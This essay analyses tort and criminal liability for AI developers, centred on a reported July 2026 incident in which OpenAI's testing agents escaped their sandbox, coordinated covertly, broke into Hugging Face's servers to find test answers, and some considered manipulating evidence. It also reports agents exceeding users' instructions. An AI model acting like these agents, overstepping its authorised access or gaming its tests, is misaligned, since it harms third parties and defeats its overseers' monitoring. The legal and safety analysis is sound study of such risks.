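# Negligence liability for AI developers whose agents cause harm, compared with the duties of nuclear engineers

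## Negligence, strict liability and crime: the legal background

When, if ever, must a company that trained an AI agent pay for harm the agent causes? And would the duties of people who build and run nuclear plants suit that company better than current law?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions itself, such as running code or using websites. The developer is the company that trains the model inside the agent, and the deployer is the business or person that puts the model to use. A developer that runs its own model is both. The question of who pays for harm caused by agents became urgent in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to.

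For now, tort law mostly determines whether AI developers are liable when their agents cause harm. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue for compensation. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists the purposes of tort law as compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring harmful conduct and, sometimes, punishing it.

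### The elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. If a driver looking at her phone hits a pedestrian and breaks his leg, then to win compensation he must prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, that the breach in fact caused his injury, that this type of harm was foreseeable, and that he suffered damage.

The duty is easy to establish here, because drivers owe reasonable care to everyone on or near the road. The broader principle in English law goes back to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the case as obliging people to avoid foreseeably injuring their "neighbours", meaning those whom their conduct closely affects. American law has a similar general duty. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024),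 companies, including AI developers, owe it to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, with or without a contract.

Breach is conduct that falls short of reasonable care, in this case looking at the phone. Factual cause means the injury would not have happened without the breach. If the pedestrian stepped out so late that an attentive driver would also have hit him, looking at the phone made no difference and the pedestrian's claim fails.

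The harm must also be of a type that a reasonable person could have anticipated, which lawyers treat as part of "proximate cause". A broken leg easily meets this requirement. The driver need only have foreseen the general kind of accident, not this particular pedestrian or crossing. But if the noise of the crash made someone three streets away drop a vase, a court would probably call that loss too remote.

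The last element of negligence is damage. Courts readily compensate bodily injury and property damage, but they are much warier of pure economic loss, such as the takings a café loses while the police close the road.

California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, states these requirements more briefly. The state's civil code, as restated in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing it.

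### How much care is reasonable?

Many negligence disputes are about breach, meaning whether the defendant acted unreasonably. Much risky conduct is lawful. Driving at night is risky, as the AI policy organisation Fathom points out, but it becomes negligent only when the driver does something unreasonable, such as speeding down a winding residential street.

The best-known attempt to say where the line falls came from a case about a barge. In January 1944 a tug crew in New York Harbor adjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, and shortly afterwards six barges, including the *Anna C*, broke adrift. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose. The court had to decide whether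 the barge's owner had also been careless and should therefore bear part of the loss.

Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that no general rule could settle when a barge needs an attendant, because the owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

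B < P × L.

A storm or a crowded harbour raises P. Hand also considered the burden of keeping an attendant aboard, and wrote that the barge must not become the attendant's prison. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, but did not decide whether the owner also needed someone aboard at night.

The same arithmetic works for an AI developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that upgrading the system that contains an agent during testing costs $2 million for a year's protection and cuts the chance of a $200 million loss in that year from 3% to 1%. The upgrade reduces the expected loss by 2% of $200 million, or $4 million, which is more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent. If the possible loss is only $50 million, the upgrade reduces the expected loss by $1 million, and a developer that leaves it out has not been negligent.

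The cost of a precaution should be compared with the loss it averts, not the whole expected loss. At a stake of $80 million, the expected loss without the upgrade is $2.4 million a year, more than the upgrade costs. But the upgrade would avert only $1.6 million of that loss, less than its cost, so the developer may still leave it out.

Hand offered his algebra to bring the idea "into relief", and a court seldom has figures to put into it. He could at least judge P from common knowledge of a busy wartime harbour, but nobody has comparable experience of a new kind of agent. Courts therefore rely on other guides. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that breaking a safety statute often counts as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and that ignoring industry standards also weighs heavily. For AI those standards are still forming, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in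 runaway AI* (2026) noted, which makes carelessness harder to prove. Fathom worries that lay jurors would have to decide, years afterwards, which tests a developer should have run in a field that has since moved on.

### Liability without carelessness

If the developer in the $200 million example buys the upgrade, a 1% chance of disaster remains, worth $2 million a year in expected losses. The victims bear those losses under negligence, because the developer took reasonable care, but the developer bears them under strict liability, which makes a defendant liable for harm whether or not it took care.

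American courts impose strict liability only in certain areas. One is abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activities, such as blasting, which remain very risky even when people carry them out with care. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how useful the activity is to society and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, for instance if models become able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, but they say courts are reluctant to add activities to this category. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

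Product liability covers harm from defective products. In its strict form, the injured person must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to show that the seller was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues caution that product liability is stricter in some states and closer to negligence in others. Its fit with AI is uncertain. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. The doctrine also depends on a sale or commercial distribution, so it does not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own company.

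An employer can also be liable without being careless itself, under the doctrine of vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*. If an employee causes a car crash while on company business, the victim can sue the employer. The doctrine covers only what employees do as part of their job, so the employer is not normally liable for what an employee does on a private errand.

Several scholars' proposals to treat AI agents like employees run into trouble when an agent acts outside its task. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that is shopping online for party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated transaction. Under the ordinary test, the fraud would fall outside the scope of employment, so nobody would be vicariously liable. The victim could sue a human employee personally, but not an AI agent. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly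 applies to AI developers today.

### Criminal fault

In tort, the victim sues and receives any damages, whereas the state prosecutes crimes, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison. Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind, and a worse state of mind makes the crime more serious.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates four levels of culpability with a drinking glass at a rooftop restaurant. A customer who throws the glass at a rival team's fan in the street, hoping to hit him, acts purposefully. One who drops it over a crowd, almost certain that it will hit somebody but not caring whether it does, acts knowingly. One who leaves it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that someone will knock it off, acts recklessly if it falls and hits a passer-by. One who leaves it there without thinking of the danger, which a reasonable person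 would have seen, acts negligently if the same thing happens.

The third and fourth customers did exactly the same thing but differed in what they knew. For a company, the evidence of what it knew may be an engineer's written warning and a record of who read it.

Criminal negligence requires more than the carelessness that is enough for liability in tort. The Model Penal Code, the model statute from which these levels come, requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes the English courts' test, which requires "such disregard for the life and safety of others" that it amounts to a crime. A driver who glances briefly at her phone and hits a pedestrian may have to pay for his broken leg, but not be guilty of manslaughter if he dies. A small class of offences requires no guilty mind. They mostly concern things like explosives and toxic substances, which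 are so clearly dangerous that anyone who handles them should know that regulations probably apply.

### Paying afterwards or asking first

Tort law applies after harm has occurred. The alternative is to require a company to get permission before it acts. Nuclear regulators do this by licensing the company that runs a plant, known as the licensee or operator. In Britain, that company must first produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough.

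Liability has some advantages over requiring permission in advance. Nobody has to write detailed rules ahead of time for a technology that changes every few months, and van der Merwe and colleagues think that many courts in many states are harder for an industry to capture than one agency. But a company cannot pay more than it has. A firm with $1 billion in assets loses no more from a $50 billion catastrophe than from a $1 billion one, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Lawsuits are also slow, and most viable claims settle before a court issues a judgment that could guide others.

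Van der Merwe and colleagues would prefer to combine regulation with liability, but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. They favour the combination because the two interact. Breaking a safety rule helps to prove negligence, while following the rules is evidence of reasonable care but not, by default, a complete defence.

### Why agents strain these rules

In the phone example, a person acted carelessly and the harm followed immediately. Axios reported a different kind of case from Australia, in which a user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The user had not asked it to hack anything, and no engineer at the developer had decided that it should.

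*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a costlier case from *The New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which he had not authorised. When he told the organisers that he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

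Cases like these make foreseeability harder to establish. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) says tort law for AI depends on the user's control of the output and the developer's ability to foresee uses and harms, and argues that agents weaken both. A defendant can then say, with some truth, that it could not have predicted the particular act.

How far that helps depends on how specifically a court describes the harm. Nobody could have predicted a sponsorship deal with a Swiss businessman, but it is now common knowledge that an agent might exceed its instructions. Yao accepts that failures of this general kind are foreseeable and that this helps to establish a duty of care. Similarly, the driver did not have to foresee the particular pedestrian. The argument should get stronger as more incidents become public. However, van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is a flexible concept,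 and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair.

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others.

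A developer will often be able to point to others who contributed to the harm. One company trains the model, another customises it and deploys the agent, a third rents out the computers, and a user sets the task. Ramakrishnan adds outside testing firms and suppliers of training data. Courts already know how to divide a loss. In the barge case, Hand split the damage from the sinking equally among the barge's owner and two other companies. Finding out who did what is hard, though. A victim whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, let alone which one.

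Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log of instructions and actions to find where it departed from the task the user had authorised. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes decide with less evidence. For example, if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without examining the software.

The kind of harm can also make a negligence claim difficult. Agents act mostly on computers, and their victims often lose money. If a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer, Ramakrishnan argues, the customer has no negligence claim under existing doctrine, because the developer owes no general duty to protect people from pure economic loss. A break-in that damages a company's property would fit the ordinary rules more easily. Where a single company both trains the model and runs the agent,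 fewer parties are involved, and more of the dispute concerns whether that company took reasonable care.

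## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026: was there negligence?

OpenAI both trained the models and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a negligence claim would mostly be about OpenAI's own conduct. Hugging Face did not sue, but the two companies have published enough about the incident to show how such a claim might have gone.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that, to find out the most the models could do, it had switched off safeguards that stop its public products from doing such work.

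OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct access to the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in software they shared. They then got out of the test environment and onto the internet, where they looked for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

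Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents also obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They were trying to pass the test. Most had already got the correct flag by cheating, but some had read online that the test also checked how an agent found the flag, so they kept going. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

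Early reports described a single rogue agent. Satter and Seetharaman's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*, put the number at about 700. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated the incident, made that estimate, and OpenAI confirmed it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) gives a larger figure of about 1,200, which includes agents that found the shared message board but took no part in the attack.

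Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and launched part of the attack from there. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Hugging Face corrected some reports that the agents had hacked Modal itself. OpenAI also found that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services, using login details that were already public. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

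Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that the company had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI system, did not know which model was behind it, and had told law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a Hugging Face customer asking whether its own data was safe. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the intrusion. By then nine days had passed since the intrusion began and a week since it ended.

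Reuters had reported most of this on 24 July, from unnamed sources. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* retells that report and adds that an OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. The dates OpenAI published a month later are close to those Reuters gave.

### Did OpenAI owe Hugging Face a duty of care?

OpenAI was probably negligent. The general duty of care extends to strangers, and it should not matter that OpenAI was only testing. According to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, developers may be liable for carelessness in developing or storing a system as well as in releasing it.

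Hugging Face is an obvious place to look for AI test answers, since its business is hosting AI models and datasets, and it was also one of OpenAI's suppliers. Both facts weaken OpenAI's best argument against owing it a duty, which is that an escaped agent could harm almost anyone with a computer on the internet, so a duty to all of them would have no limit. Courts do worry about this, particularly when the loss is financial. If the agents' conduct broke the terms that OpenAI had accepted as a customer, Hugging Face might also have a claim in contract, though such terms often limit what either side can recover.

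### Was OpenAI careless?

The best evidence of carelessness is what OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed the shared software by overloading it, and investigators then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

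After the crash, OpenAI cut off the agents' access, fixed the flaw they had used and told the software's maker about it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. The agents then got out through a different, previously unknown flaw. A company is not careless merely because it failed to fix a flaw that nobody knew about, but by 7 July OpenAI knew that these agents could find unknown flaws and would use them, so fixing one flaw was weak protection against the next.

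Some security researchers blamed human error, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI*, because OpenAI may not have isolated its test environment properly. Poor isolation would make carelessness easier to prove, but OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined several unknown flaws.

Hugging Face would find it easier to argue that OpenAI was negligent in its monitoring. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and look for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The agents' reasoning in the tests contained many such signs. One agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this was arguably unauthorised.

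Judge Hand's formula from the barge case, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it averts, suits this argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring the test would have cost $100,000 in computing and staff time and cut the chance of a break-in at another company by 10 percentage points. Leaving out the monitoring would then be careless if the average loss from such a break-in exceeded $1 million. The relevant loss is what OpenAI should have expected beforehand, including the chance that agents would damage a hospital or a bank, and not just the loss Hugging Face suffered. The extra cost was probably modest, because OpenAI had already built the monitors.

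OpenAI can answer that the purpose of the test was safety, since a developer cannot find out how dangerous a model is if the model refuses to try. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*, a commentary by lawyers who advise on data security, nevertheless argues that disabling safeguards and then running powerful models in a poorly contained environment begins to look like a failure to take reasonable care. The need for a realistic test explains why OpenAI removed the refusals but not why monitors were missing, since a monitor that only watches would not have lowered a model's score.

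People familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once and staff struggle to follow them all in real time. That is more a reason to use automated monitors than an excuse for not having them. OpenAI would also find it hard to argue that the agents hid their actions. METR and Redwood Research found that one in five of the agents they examined had expressed clear interest in manipulating evidence, but OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use.

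OpenAI has also come close to admitting fault. Its August blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report published the same day says only that they "could have" done so. Both sentences mention the benefit of hindsight, but a court would have to judge OpenAI by what it knew or should have known in early July. American courts generally do not accept improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence, so Hugging Face could not simply cite the monitoring OpenAI introduced later.

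Another possible defence is that competitors did no better. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Following industry practice helps a defendant but is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tug owners had not fitted them either.

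On the published facts, Hugging Face has the stronger argument. Its best point is that OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, after agents had taken over an internal system, without turning on monitors it already had.

### Would more care have prevented the break-in?

Hugging Face would also have to prove that the carelessness caused its loss. The standard of proof is a likelihood of more than 50%, as another Lawfare article explains. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which found that its monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

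That evidence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI was describing its late-August system, after it had used knowledge of this incident to improve the monitors, and the July version might have missed more. Second, an alert helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June staff had looked into an alert and let the test continue. But it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that its staff would have ignored another warning, because that would itself suggest carelessness.

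A simpler argument is that OpenAI should not have restarted the tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking cybersecurity tests after the restart, so this attack would not have happened if OpenAI had kept those tests off while it investigated.

OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was partly to blame. The agents got in with login details that Hugging Face's users had left in public, and they exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets. This argument would probably not defeat the claim, because a sandbox for agents that hack is supposed to protect other people's computers, including those with flaws. If Hugging Face had been careless about its own security, though, a court could reduce the damages it receives, much as Hand made the barge's owner bear part of the loss.

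### Was this kind of harm foreseeable?

OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and, in its technical report, described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves through a hidden message board and attack another company to get test answers.

But OpenAI needed to foresee only the general kind of harm, which was that agents trying to break into software might break into somebody else's. It could hardly call that risk unforeseeable, because it built the sandbox partly to guard against it. Its technical report lists unauthorised network activity and access to prohibited destinations among the risks that its controls were meant to address.

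A smaller incident of the same kind came before the July attack. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from September, reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI confirms in its report that agents used six exposed Hugging Face logins on 26 May, but says they did so during unrelated work and that it has no evidence of a link to the July attack. The May incident would be strong evidence for Hugging Face if OpenAI's staff knew before July that agents had used those accounts. If they found out only during the later investigation, Hugging Face would have to argue that they should have known earlier.

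OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand the significance of the message board. That may be true, but an internal team had seen the board in May, and courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company.

Some of the most striking evidence came too late to count against OpenAI here. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The report describes a model that tried to break into the institute's test systems to find answers to an impossible task. The institute published it in late July, after the attack, and the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta came later still.

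The disclosures would matter a great deal in the next case. After OpenAI's disclosure, another developer could have argued that the problem lay in OpenAI's training methods. That argument became much harder to make once Anthropic reported that its models had done something similar, and harder still after Meta's disclosure. Each disclosure put the whole industry on notice from the day it appeared, but it counts most heavily against the company that made it. Anthropic and Meta were each on notice from the day they discovered their own incidents, and a second failure of the same kind would look much worse than the first.

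A developer will find it hard to argue that only tests of hacking skills need careful containment, because the problem extends to other tasks. OpenAI said that its agents had also cheated on tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein database. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test.

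### What damage could Hugging Face claim?

The claim is most likely to fail on the question of harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, hire outside forensic specialists and reconstruct an attack of more than 17,000 recorded actions. The agents copied data and code, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. Nobody was hurt. Porcaro, who argues for strict liability, calls the reported loss of data "fairly benign".

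The obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which a person whose only loss is financial, with no injury or damage to their property, usually cannot recover it in negligence. Courts adopted the rule because one careless act can cost very many people money. In 2015, a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company in negligence, partly because there was no clear place to draw the line on who could claim.

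The rule applies differently to someone whose property has been damaged. If a driver crashes into a café rather than just blocking the road outside, the owner can usually recover both the cost of repairs and the income lost while the café is shut. What Hugging Face could recover therefore depends largely on whether it suffered property damage.

Hugging Face would argue that it suffered property damage. Agents took control of its machines, and it had to rebuild them before it could trust them again. It was also the direct target of the attack, so letting it recover damages would not allow claims from an unlimited number of others. OpenAI would argue that the hardware still worked and that copying a file leaves the original in place.

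A California case on a different tort, trespass to personal property, suggests how a court might choose. In *Intel Corp v Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent mass emails to Intel's staff. The state's supreme court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Hugging Face has a stronger case than Intel did, because its machines needed rebuilding. It might well recover the cost of rebuilding them, and perhaps the cost of the related investigation. The copied data is a weaker basis for a claim.

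Much of the loss from the stolen test answers may be hard to recover in negligence. Agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, and a test is worth less once its answers are public. Much of that loss would fall on whoever created the test, and for them it would be purely financial. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, writes that tort law does not generally make developers pay for economic injuries caused by bad code. An agent breaking into a stranger's computer is rather different from a program crashing, and Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to financial losses when a model behaves like a human wrongdoer, which they have not yet clearly done.

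The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, fits the loss better than negligence does, because it allows some victims to sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion. But as the Mondaq commentary points out, the Act requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Hugging Face could therefore be left with a negligence claim, which does not require intent but may not cover all its costs.

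### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face's public statements were conciliatory from the start. When OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In OpenAI's announcement, he thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

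A week later Delangue demanded that OpenAI release complete records of what the agents had done and commit $100 million worth of computing power to help developers and researchers build better defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* likened this to an invoice and noted that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand. The comparison is a little misleading, because Delangue was asking for resources for the wider field, not compensation for Hugging Face's losses. TechSpot interpreted the demands as an attempt to make the incident a problem for the whole industry rather than one company's failure.

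None of these statements gives a legal reason for not suing, since negligence does not require malice. Delangue did not mention some other plausible reasons. The recoverable damages might be small next to the cost of a lawsuit, and OpenAI's lawyers would have examined Hugging Face's own security in detail. OpenAI is also a customer, and after the attack it gave Hugging Face access to a programme that provides its models for cyber defence. These reasons are guesses, and Hugging Face could still sue, because the time limits for such claims usually run for years.

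State officials may uncover more evidence in the meantime. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incident. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents, which Axios took as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. Those documents could show who knew about the agents' behaviour in May and June, and why the tests restarted on 7 July.

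## Who answers for an agent: the suit against OpenAI and a deleted database

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI over the July intrusion, but two other plaintiffs have. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that LASST sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC thought this was the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm its rogue systems caused.

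A negligence claim by LASST would almost certainly have failed, because nobody hacked the group. It lost only staff time, and OpenAI had no obvious duty to protect it from that. Winning would not have helped much either, because negligence claims normally lead to damages, and LASST wants a court order changing how OpenAI works.

### The claims against OpenAI

LASST relies on two California statutes together. One is the computer crime law, section 502 of the California Penal Code (2024), which makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer without permission, or to cause such access. The penalties depend partly on how much the victim spends checking for damage. If that exceeds $5,000, the offender can go to prison for up to three years. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for viruses and similar code.

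Section 502 also allows civil claims, but only by the owner or lessee of the computer or data. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice. Breaking another statute, such as section 502, counts as unlawful. LASST also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving others to bear the costs of its unsafe decisions. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, notes that this argument alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

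Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST asks only for injunctions and its legal fees. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. If OpenAI broke the injunction, the court could punish it for contempt.

Whitmer told Axios that he hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. The ban on knowing access that LASST seeks might do little. By OpenAI's account, nobody at the company knew its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after they had stopped, so such a ban might not have prevented the July attack. An order to monitor every cybersecurity test, or to stop testing after an escape, would address the problem more directly. LASST also wants the court to ban unfair practices that threaten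 serious harm to the public. That could cover careless testing, but it is so broad that OpenAI might reasonably ask what it must do to comply.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the intrusion a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December.

### What "knowingly" requires

Section 502 requires knowledge, whereas in negligence it is enough that OpenAI should have known about the danger. In California criminal law, a person acts knowingly if they know the relevant facts, even if they do not know that the act is illegal. LASST therefore has to prove that OpenAI knew about the unauthorised access, or was wilfully blind to it, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew the access was illegal.

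LASST first argues that the agents knew their conduct was wrong. The complaint draws on METR's investigation, which found that some agents had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If human employees had written that while breaking into a competitor's servers for their employer, a court might well treat their knowledge as the company's. But an agent is not a legal person, and it is an open question whether a model's written reasoning can count as the knowledge of the company running it.

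The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The US Supreme Court explained wilful blindness in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning of it. A manager who strongly suspects that agents are attacking another company and tells staff not to open the logs is wilfully blind, while one who never thinks to turn on the monitors is only careless.

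OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July without those monitors is good evidence of negligence, but LASST would need more evidence to show wilful blindness, such as a message in which someone predicted another escape and decided not to look for it.

The claim about a computer contaminant is slightly easier to prove because, under California's model jury instruction for these claims, *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act*, the plaintiff need not prove a lack of permission. But the defendant must still have introduced the contaminant knowingly.

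Proof of knowledge would help Hugging Face more than it would help LASST. Under section 502, Hugging Face could recover what it reasonably spent checking whether the agents had altered or deleted anything. Those costs might be hard to recover in negligence. It has three years to sue from the intrusion or from its discovery of the damage, whichever is later.

### Can a group that nobody hacked sue?

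A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The state's voters added this requirement in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing businesses without an injured client. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours explaining the intrusion to regulators and others, including at three briefings, time they would otherwise have spent on other projects.

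That may be enough to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The state's supreme court held that an organisation can sue over such time if it was spent responding to a threat to a genuine mission the organisation already had. Time spent on the lawsuit, or preparing for it, does not count.

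LASST fits this rule fairly well because it exists to advocate for safe technology. OpenAI can argue that explaining AI incidents to regulators is LASST's ordinary work, so it diverted no resources, and that it spent some of the hours preparing for the lawsuit. OpenAI can also argue that the insurer's policy affected the association's own members, whereas the agents did nothing to LASST. But this last argument is weaker, because the court in *Aetna* relied on the resources the association itself spent and not on its members' losses.

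California's attorney general, however, can enforce the Unfair Competition Law without having suffered any loss. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing and created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a community. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

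Although California is not suing for negligence, much of its argument would fit a negligence claim. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents before July bear on what OpenAI could have foreseen then, but all of them would count against it if something similar happened now.

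OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). As with the tugs that had no radios, carelessness across the whole industry would not excuse OpenAI.

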